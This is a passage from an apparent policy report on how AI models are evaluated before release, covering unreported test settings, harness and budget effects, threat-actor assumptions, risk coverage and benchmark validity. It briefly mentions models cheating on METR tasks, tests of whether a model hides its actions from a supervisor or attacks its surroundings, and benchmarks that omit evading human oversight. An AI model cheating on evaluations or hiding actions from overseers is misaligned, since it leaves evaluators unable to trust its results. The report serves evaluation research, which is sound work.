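Developers could choose different set-ups without misleading anyone if they described them fully. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether a few basic settings were reported with the scores. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps, they also include the harness and the limits on the run.

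After the team grouped duplicate reports, 96.5% of the results were missing at least one of these settings. The team also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

Some of this gap may come from how the team collected its data. It drew on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, which may omit details from developers' technical documents. Google, for instance, has published a separate document on its methods with recent releases. Still, a reader who relies on these public records usually cannot reconstruct the test.

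Independent repetition could reveal when a set-up has distorted a score, but it is rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings. The team also found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

Readers could easily make too much of that figure. Only 7.2% of pairings with more than one reporter had a gap above 5% between the parties. The 5% cut-off also does not account for chance. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that answers about 75% correctly could easily score six points higher or lower on a second run if its answers vary at random. The 94 cases therefore mix real differences in testing with noise, and nobody can tell how much of each without knowing the settings.

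The problem is also less severe for safety benchmarks than for some others. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks and 15.1% for agentic ones. But tests of hacking or autonomous work tend to be agentic, so decisions about dangerous capabilities may depend on the results that outsiders check least.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

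Giving two models the same tasks also has a statistical advantage. In an invented example, models A and B both attempt 500 tasks. A solves 400 (80%) and B solves 380 (76%). Their results overlap as follows.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 360 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

Someone who knows only the two percentages might treat them as independent samples. With *n* tasks for each model and success rates *p*_A and *p*_B, the standard error of the difference would be

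SE = √[*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n* + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*] = √[(0.16 + 0.1824)/500] ≈ 0.026.

The gap of 0.04 is then about 1.5 standard errors. If the models were equally good at this kind of task, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight, and few people would want to base a decision on such a gap.

But A and B attempted the same tasks. The 360 that both solved and the 80 that neither solved do not help to show which model is better, so the comparison depends on the other 60. If *b* is the number that only A solved and *c* the number that only B solved, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 20/500 = 0.04, as before. Its standard error is now

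SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n* = √(60 − 0.8)/500 ≈ 0.015.

The gap is now about 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large only about one time in a hundred. The estimate is more precise because the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of its effect on the gap cancels out. With separate sets, the testers would need about 1,450 tasks per model to get the same precision.

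This calculation requires results for each task, which the headline scores do not provide. The same four-point gap would be about 4.6 standard errors if A had solved everything B solved and 20 more tasks, but about 1.4 if their successes had overlapped as little as possible. Developers could publish a list of passes and failures with a code for each task, even when the tasks have to stay secret. For SWE-bench Verified, subsets of 489 and 477 tasks must share at least 466, so outsiders could use such lists to compare the models on the shared tasks.

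Using the same tasks does not remove the effect of other differences in the set-up. If A had reasoning switched on and B did not, the gap of 2.6 standard errors would be good evidence that the scores differ, but the settings might explain some or all of that gap.

### Different assumed attackers

Two developers can use the same tasks and tools and still reach conclusions that can't be compared, because they assume different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, looked at how the safety policies of twelve AI developers describe the people who might misuse their models. Amazon's policy gives the example of a hacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject. Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies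 mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

How testers should run a test and read the result depends on the attacker they assume. A model with a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent try has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Five tries might be realistic for an impatient amateur, and a hundred for a criminal group with money and several weeks to spare. Fixing the number of tries therefore builds an assumption about the attacker into the protocol, even if its designers didn't intend it.

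Attackers also differ in what they could do without the model. Developers often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger that already exists. Clear instructions for growing a virus might greatly help a novice but add nothing to what a trained virologist already knows. If one company assumes the attacker is a novice and another assumes a virologist, they can report different levels of marginal risk for equally capable models.

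Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before a test by filling in six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One objection is that companies have good reasons to worry about different attackers, so a common framework would constrain them. Zhang answers that the framework only fixes how companies describe an attacker, and they can still disagree about which one matters. As a reporting rule, the framework would take little freedom away from testers.

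Zhang's argument is mostly conceptual. Zhang shows that the policies describe attackers inconsistently, but does not present two evaluations whose results conflicted for this reason. The closest evidence comes from another field, in a study Zhang cites by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence came from differences in which attributes they assessed.

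### What a common harness can miss

Identical prompts and tools may suit one model better than another, which biases comparisons, but the problem is more serious when testers want to rule out a danger. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim the test is meant to support. To claim that one model outperforms another, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a common harness or a fixed set of them. To claim they have found what a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user might reasonably build.

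OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A long attack can produce more text than a model can process at once, so some harnesses use compaction, which shortens the session record while keeping what the model needs for the task. GPT-5.5 did better on the ranges with compaction, so testers who left it out would have underestimated the model, even if they had tested every other model the same way.

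A low score under a common harness is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high one. A model that breaks into a realistic system during the test has the ability to do so, but a failure shows only that the model fails under that harness, and an attacker could build a different one. A developer that wants to release a model because it lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to show that the model would still have failed after reasonable efforts to improve the harness. Results from the common harness alone cannot show this, however many models the testers run.

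Computing budgets raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. A protocol that limited every model to 10 million tokens would have missed this improvement. Performance was still improving at the highest budget the institute tried, so even the result at 100 million tokens is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more.

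Testers can give models equal budgets of tokens, money or time, but usually not all three at once, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work and their prices differ. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose one model succeeds on 10% of tries at $2 a try, and another on 40% of tries at $20 a try. An attacker who can keep trying would expect to spend $20 per success with the first model and $50 with the second, even though the first succeeds less often. This comparison only holds where the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded, as is often the case in hacking.

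OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could exaggerate the risk from the attackers it is supposed to represent. If an evaluator spends $10 million to get round a safeguard, that does not show that a casual attacker could do it. Testers need a realistic attacker in mind to decide when to stop, which is a practical reason to adopt something like Zhang's descriptions.

Letting developers choose their own harness does not guarantee a thorough search for a model's capabilities. A company that tunes its harness to score well on a coding benchmark has a reason to stop early on a hacking test if a high score would delay a release. A common harness at least sets a minimum standard of testing that the developer cannot lower. For a similar purpose, OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to test its models' capabilities at least once in Codex, its own coding tool.

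It also gives the open-source Codex CLI as an example of a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This could be convenient, but the LessWrong post mentions the argument that developers train models to work well with particular tools. If OpenAI trains its models to work with Codex, a comparison inside Codex might favour them. An outside organisation could choose the harness instead, though it would still need one that no model fits perfectly.

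### Fixing the scoring but not the prompts

A test has two stages, and testers can standardise one without the other. The model first produces an answer or carries out a task, and then a person or a program scores the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science relies on this distinction when it asks for uniform scoring but flexible prompts and settings.

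Testers gain little from scoring models differently. If a lenient grader marks model A's answers and a strict one marks model B's, A may score higher because of the grader. Testers also gain little from combining several attempts differently for each model, since an average, a majority vote and a best-of-ten score measure different things.

Giving two models the same prompt, by contrast, can put one at a disadvantage. In the earlier hacking example, the shared harness used a format that did not suit Developer B's model. If testers correct the format for that model, the conditions become less similar, but the result is a better measure of its ability. The Network gives a similar reason for letting prompts differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

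Two evaluators can follow the same protocol exactly and still test slightly different systems. The Network notes that companies hosting the same model can offer it with different limits on text length or with its numbers stored less precisely, which may weaken it. Results can also vary because of how the provider groups requests from different users, even when testers set the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness.

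### Reporting both results

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models, and 99.9% on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

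This is strong evidence that a set-up can matter as much as the model, and that a common harness can hide what a model can do. A reader who saw 62.7% one month and 99.9% the next might have concluded that OpenAI had made a breakthrough, when only the harness had changed. If a pass mark fell between the two scores, the choice of harness would decide whether the model passed, as in the hacking example. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, and a hacking test might respond less to a change of harness, but the GPT-5.5 and token-budget results suggest that the effect extends beyond puzzles.

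The foundation reported both scores. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends the same for benchmark results in general, as part of a proposal for outside organisations to run the tests. The 62.7% can be compared with another model's score on the standard harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with its developer's support, but comparing it with a rival's standard score would be unfair, since the rival might also improve with its own developer's tools.

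Producing two scores takes more resources than producing one, and tuned scores can be hard to compare because one team may spend a day improving its harness and another a month. OpenAI considers a custom harness for every model and task ideal for eliciting capability but currently impractical. For comparisons, its compromise is to choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance, which would give every model the same several chances to be tested with one that suits it.

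Testers who report the best of several results must allow for luck. If five harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent random error of two percentage points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Every model's score would rise by a similar amount, so comparisons between models might still hold, but a score close to a threshold could fall on the wrong side of it. Testers can remove this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, as the Network advises for tuning.

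Comparisons over time also require retesting old models when the set-up changes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time a person needs for the task. OpenAI cites METR's approach as a good use of fixed conditions. For each batch of estimates, METR uses common tasks and scoring and a small set of harnesses. When it expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and evaluated models again so that readers could compare them under the new conditions.

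For a decision about a dangerous ability, testers can save money by running the common harness first. If the model exceeds the threshold and the testers have checked that it did not cheat, they have enough evidence to act. Excluding successes gained by cheating cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6. If the model scores below the threshold, testers should tune the harness and raise the budget before concluding that it lacks the ability. If its performance is still rising when they run out of money, they can report the level it reached but not its limit.

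## Which risks fixed tests reach

A comparison between two models covers only the tasks both attempted, even when testers match the conditions carefully. Decision-makers also need to know what those tasks leave out. Coverage is the share of relevant risks, uses and conditions that the tests reach, but the word has two senses in this debate.

A grid of test results has a row for each model and a column for each test. Grid coverage is the share of cells that contain a result, while risk coverage is the share of relevant dangers that the tests address. If ten developers all ran the same five tests for toxic language, they would fill every cell, but the grid would contain nothing about hacking. Standardisation raises grid coverage directly because everyone runs the same tests, but it raises risk coverage only if someone chooses the tests to address more of the relevant dangers.

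### Filling in the grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a set of tests with 16 core scenarios. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising news in English. The team found that earlier work had tested 30 prominent models on an average of 17.9% of these scenarios, or about 86 of the 480 possible pairs of model and scenario. This count was generous because it included any published result, whatever the test conditions. Two major models, Google's T5 and an early one from Anthropic, were not tested on any of the same datasets in the papers that introduced them.

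The team then ran all 30 models with the same prompting method and raised the figure to 96%. Technical problems with some models accounted for the other 4%. The whole exercise, including 26 more scenarios on narrower topics, cost $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

HELM also covered more risks than earlier work. Where possible, the team measured seven things in each core scenario, including accuracy, toxicity, bias and fairness, which covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. Of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream testing. A common protocol can therefore improve both kinds of coverage at once. But every scenario was in English, and the narrower topics included disinformation but not hacking or weapons, which were probably less pressing dangers with the models of 2022.

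Later studies have filled in more of the grid. *VHELM* (2024) tested 22 models that handle both images and text on nine aspects, again with standard prompts and metrics. HELM Safety, described earlier, did the same for 24 models on five safety benchmarks. The grid has also grown enormously. The *Evaluation Cards* study, described earlier, covered thousands of models and hundreds of benchmarks, but its results would fill less than 3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This suggests that common protocols have filled only small areas of the grid. It does not mean that coverage has fallen since 2022, because many of those pairs would be pointless to test.

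### Counting questions by risk

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which risks popular benchmarks cover, using the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) listed in Europe's Code of Practice. They picked five benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of the six benchmarks' 194,955 questions with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested.

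| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
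| Automated AI research | 0 |

In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the Code tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliability. These shares overlap because one question can belong to several categories. The larger totals differ slightly between the study's tables, but not by enough to affect the pattern.

Some of the large totals also overstate how well the risks are tested. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and are included because a wrong answer is a false statement. Another 813 questions are counted as tests of whether a model's goals conflict with human intentions or values, but most of them are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model could answer these perfectly and still behave badly.

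The zeros apply only to the six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which might have covered some hacking or automated research, and confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR. The six also exclude SecureBio, which concerns biological risks, although they found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. As described earlier, Anthropic has reported results on hacking benchmarks and tests of autonomy. The study is therefore good evidence that popular question sets provide little evidence about the gravest risks, but not that developers fail to test for them. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests are not part of any standard public system of accountability. That is a fair complaint on behalf of outsiders, though a developer's own board may have seen the results.

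The labelling is also open to some doubt. The team compared Gemini's labels with human experts' labels on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, a sample of 597 would probably contain none. The check therefore mostly shows that Gemini can recognise the common categories.

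Counting questions is a crude measure. A several-hour exercise on a simulated network may reveal more about a model's hacking ability than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

### What developers report about social impacts

Developers report little about bias, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), even though more than 56,000 test questions make it look like one of the best-covered risks. The study collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. Annotators scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand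 the result in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because the team found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject. Nearly all of those studies would therefore have had something to report, whereas a developer's report counted even if it never mentioned the subject.

The decline over time is more informative. The four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on environmental costs, and the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The mix of developers changed, but the team also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

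The two studies are compatible because one counts the questions developers could use and the other covers what developers have disclosed. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, supplies 96.4% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted. Any developer can use it, but a developer may not run it or may publish a score without explaining it.

Reuel and colleagues chose categories that exclude dangers such as biological weapons, so they left out joint evaluations with Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. They also scored whether a source reported an evaluation, without judging its quality. A developer could therefore get full marks for a detailed account of a poor test.

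### Known and unknown risks

A third study, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from the research literature and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks.

- 170 tested for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
- 33 looked for new forms of a risk that researchers had anticipated, for example by automatically generating variations on an attack.
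- 5 dealt with problems familiar from other research on machine learning but rarely treated as safety concerns, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data.
- 2 searched for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The imbalance exists partly because somebody has to write a benchmark's questions, and it is hard to write a question about a danger that nobody has thought of. The review counts each benchmark once, however many developers use it, so the 81% in the first group does not mean that 81% of testing effort goes to known risks.

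Two other findings are harder to excuse. Only 72 of the benchmarks, or 34%, explicitly stated which risks they did not cover. And 143 relied on single question-and-answer exchanges, although many people use AI models in long conversations or give them tools. The designers of these benchmarks knew about conversations and tools, so they chose to leave them out, and a different protocol could include them.

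The three studies looked at popular question sets, disclosures about social impacts, and published benchmarks, but none examined all the evidence a company had when it decided to release a model. Each result also depends on the list of risks used. A set of tests might cover most of the Code's list and almost none of the social impacts, and there is no neutral list for deciding which result is the true coverage.

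### How much an untested condition can matter

Some simple arithmetic shows why coverage can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an assistant reveals private information. It runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

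(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is reassuring, but only about conditions like those in the trials. Now suppose that 2% of real use lies outside them, perhaps because some customers write in a language that the developer did not test, and that the developer knows nothing about how the assistant behaves there. It cannot rule out that the assistant fails every time. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then

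0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

Almost all of this comes from the untested 2%. If the developer runs ten times as many trials of the same kind, again without a failure, the bound for the tested conditions falls to 0.01%. But the overall bound is still 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1, or about 2.0%, so the 27,000 extra trials have hardly reduced the uncertainty.

Running 300 of the original 3,000 trials in the missing language would have worked much better. With no failures in either group, the bounds would be about 0.14% for the familiar conditions and 1.2% for the new one. These are 97.5% bounds, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The overall bound would be about 0.16%. A protocol that fixes all 3,000 trials in advance would include trials in the missing language only if its designers had thought of it.

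The developer can move trials only to conditions it has identified. For conditions nobody has noticed, it has to rely on less structured evidence, such as failures found once people use the model.

The trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 2.1%, but that figure is not an estimate of how often the assistant will fail. A developer usually knows something about untested conditions. If it had good reason to believe the assistant fails at most 10% of the time in the untested language, the overall bound would fall to about 0.3%.

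In other ways the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes independent trials, and 3,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. It also assumes that the untested share stays at 2%. This may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but an attacker will look for the conditions in which the safeguards fail, and after finding them may make every request under those untested conditions.

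Yu and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to combine a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. The other is to add a safety margin to the benchmark result, as engineers do when they build a structure to bear more than the expected load. Adding a margin treats the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, but a benchmark of unusually hostile prompts could produce far more failures than ordinary use would. The first remedy would correct for this if the developer has good data on how people use the model. The size of the margin would remain a matter of judgement, and Yu and colleagues propose asking experts how much worse failures could plausibly become.

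### Why the gaps persist

Part of the explanation is the cost of scoring. An exam question has an answer key, so a program can mark a hundred thousand answers cheaply. To find out whether a model hides its actions from a supervisor during a long task, testers have to build a realistic setting and decide what counts as hiding. Designers who want a large, cheap and repeatable test will tend to choose exam questions.

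The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this effect. To limit it, the Network advises evaluators to justify using automated scoring and to check the scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This check would catch a program that marks answers wrongly, but would miss any risk that the designers dropped at the start because no program could mark it.

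Prandi and colleagues give an example of how scoring in text can distort coverage. They count 9,502 questions on processing several kinds of input, such as images and sound, the best-covered capability in the Code. But most of these questions only describe a picture or diagram in words and do not test whether a model can interpret a sensitive photograph or help someone make a convincing fake video.

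Commercial and political pressures also affect which risks developers evaluate and report. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often take place only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies concentrate on toxic language because it could damage their reputation. A third called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing. Ten interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes are consistent with the decline in environmental reporting. Machine scoring cannot explain that decline, because developers had already shown they could report the figures.

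Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they usually cannot find out how much electricity it took to train or what the people who labelled the data were paid. Standardisation would help here, because a rule requiring every developer to disclose these facts would fill the gap without a benchmark.

### What the guidance leaves out

The most detailed guidance covers a fairly small part of the testing behind a release decision. The Network's document lists six kinds of evaluation as out of scope:

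- safeguard tests and red-teaming
- tests of agents
- assessments by specialists of whether a model can do expert work at a professional level
- tests of propensities
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field

The document also does not cover how to build a new test. The Network says that it may cover the omitted types later and that many of its recommendations also apply to agents. For the additional problems that agents raise, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, the American draft described earlier.

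OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra relied on expert attacks on hardened targets, a test of whether Astra would attack its surroundings, and safeguard tests, all of which fall outside the scope of the Network's document. An evaluator who followed the document perfectly would have produced little of the evidence that decided the case. The document's scope is clear, so this is no reason to reject it, but a government would be making a mistake if it adopted the document as the complete standard for release decisions.

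NIST's draft attracted similar complaints during its consultation. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked the agency to treat reliability as a separate aim of evaluation. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. In their view, accuracy alone does not show whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions or can tell when it is likely to fail, or how much harm its failures do. An accuracy score counts returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a company's database as one failure each.

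Two agents with the same score can differ in consistency. Suppose each scores 70%, but the first always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any task. If each attempts every task five times, the first will solve 70% of the tasks on all five attempts, and the second only about 17% (0.7^5). A company could use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but this would not work for the second, which can fail any task.

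The researchers also compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They describe these findings as preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. But their proposals would be simple to add to a standard protocol. Testers would run every task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults such as a failed connection, and ask the agent how confident it is. The main drawback is that running each task five times takes roughly five times as much computing as running it once.

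Civil rights groups strongly supported consistent evaluation but objected that NIST's draft gave too little guidance on discrimination. Eighteen organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, signed the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), in which they asked NIST to recommend two tests for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. A test for disparate treatment checks whether a model responds differently to identical requests from people of different groups. A test for disparate impact checks whether the model's outputs leave one group worse off, even if it treats all requests the same way.

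NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered home buyers towards particular neighbourhoods by race when recommending houses. The letter gives no figures for how often this happened, so it is not evidence of how serious the problem is, but it is useful as a report on the method. NFHA concluded that the most important choices come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the relevant harm if they choose badly. Its staff also read the raw results and found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

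NIST would find it harder to satisfy the civil rights groups than the Princeton researchers. Repeated runs can be added to almost any benchmark, but someone would first have to build a benchmark for housing discrimination, and NIST would have to decide which domains deserve that effort. The draft is apparently still not final, so it is unclear whether NIST will accept either proposal.

### The case for a common minimum

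Supporters of shared tests can reply that nobody meant them to be complete. The Network recommends a "layered" approach in which automated tests provide a foundation and evaluators add other kinds of test. Liang and colleagues made recognising incompleteness one of the principles of HELM. They first listed the uses and qualities that an ideal evaluation would cover, then chose a subset to test, so they could say what was missing, such as neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness. A developer that picks its own tests from scratch has no such list, and readers may not notice what it has left out.

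The mapping studies support this argument. Prandi and colleagues could report that no question dealt with evading human oversight because the European Code lists that ability. Standardising the list of risks helps reveal such gaps while leaving testers free to choose how they investigate each risk.

But a minimum makes gaps visible only if its designers publish what it omits, and about two-thirds of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed came without such an account. Evaluators also cannot use a list to find a risk that is not on it. And people may come to treat the minimum as sufficient, as a developer would if it used benchmark scores to claim the European Code's exemption from outside evaluation.

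Prandi and colleagues suggest two ways to fill the gaps in public benchmarks. One is a single large benchmark built around the Code's categories, which would make it easy to compare models on every listed risk. The other is a collection of specialised tests, such as tests for hacking in an isolated environment and for dangerous behaviour by autonomous agents. They consider the collection more practical, and it would let specialists design each test in depth. They also advise regulators to ask for results from red-teaming and from monitoring models in use, because benchmarks alone would not be enough.

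An easier step would be to include the shared list of risks in every release report, with the evidence beside each risk and a blank where nobody has tested. Developers would not have to run any new tests, and a board or regulator could see the blanks before deciding whether low scores on the tested risks were enough.

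## Whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it

A safety test in a release report may reveal little about the danger it was meant to assess. Suppose a model does badly on 200 written questions about virology, and its developer concludes that the model could not help an amateur make a virus. That conclusion is about what a person could do in a laboratory, which the questions did not test.

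### Validity, reliability and coverage

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property its users claim it measures. Here the property is practical knowledge of virology. If the model knew the answers but lost marks for writing them in the wrong format, the test would have low construct validity. External validity is how far a result holds outside the test conditions. Even if a model understands virology well, an amateur might be unable to follow its advice in a laboratory.

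A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The virology test could be perfectly reliable but still invalid, if it measures the wrong thing. Coverage is about which risks the tests address, so even a flawless virology test provides no evidence about hacking. Standardisation can improve reliability directly, but if every developer runs the same invalid test in the same way, their scores will be comparable but still misleading.

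Nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as they could measure a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities can be told apart by their results. A simple statistical model for both treats the score of AI model *i* on test *j* as

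*x*_ij = *μ*_j + *λ*_j *θ*_i + *ε*_ij,

where *μ*_j is the average score on the test, *θ*_i is the AI model's ability, *λ*_j is how strongly the test reflects that ability, and *ε*_ij is everything else, including luck. On standardised scales, two tests of one ability that each have a *λ* of 0.8 should have a correlation of about 0.64.

The discriminant check often fails for AI models because newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), cites research which found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. A developer could then present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is known as "safetywashing".

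### Accuracy on one set of questions and on similar ones

Before asking what a test measures, evaluators have to decide which questions its score is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

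Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, and gives the same answers on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no uncertainty from run to run. But another 200 questions of the same type might have been slightly easier or harder for it. If the 200 are a random sample from the wider population, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

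The 95% interval therefore runs from about 64% to 76%, and running the same questions again cannot narrow it.

An inconsistent model, like the agent described earlier with a 70% chance of solving any task, would also have a standard error of 3.2 points after one run, but ten runs of each question would reduce it to about 1.0. In general, with *n* questions and *m* independent runs of each,

SE² (benchmark) = *W*/(*nm*) and SE² (generalised) = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*),

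where *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question and *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The consistent model has a *B* of 0.21 and a *W* of 0, and the inconsistent one has the reverse.

Release decisions usually depend on how a model performs across the wider population of tasks. In the earlier hacking example, a model that solves 23 of the 50 tasks on every run has certainly scored below the 50% pass mark. But with a standard error of about 7 points, it could still solve more than half of the similar tasks an attacker might choose. According to a summary of the publication, NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

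NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a technique common in other fields, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In its simplest form, such an analysis assumes that

log[*p*_ij/(1 − *p*_ij)] = *θ*_i + *b*_j,

where *p*_ij is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *θ*_i is the model's ability and *b*_j is how easy the question is. The method treats the values of *b*_j as random draws from a bell curve. In NIST's results it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

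The technique also gives evidence about validity. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. A board should therefore be cautious about claims that a model can answer "expert-level" questions. Unusual difficulty estimates can also help testers find questions that may be faulty.

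Generalised accuracy estimates how well a model would answer questions similar to those in a benchmark, and only if the benchmark is a fair sample of such questions. Better statistics therefore do not justify drawing conclusions about harm in a laboratory from a score on written questions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmarks are not built from a fair sample. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They searched about 46,000 papers by keyword, used a language model to discard unsuitable ones, and had 29 experts examine the rest.

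The designers took all their questions from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because contestants cannot use calculators. A good score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. For example, alignment benchmarks commonly target harmlessness, but people disagree about what it means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

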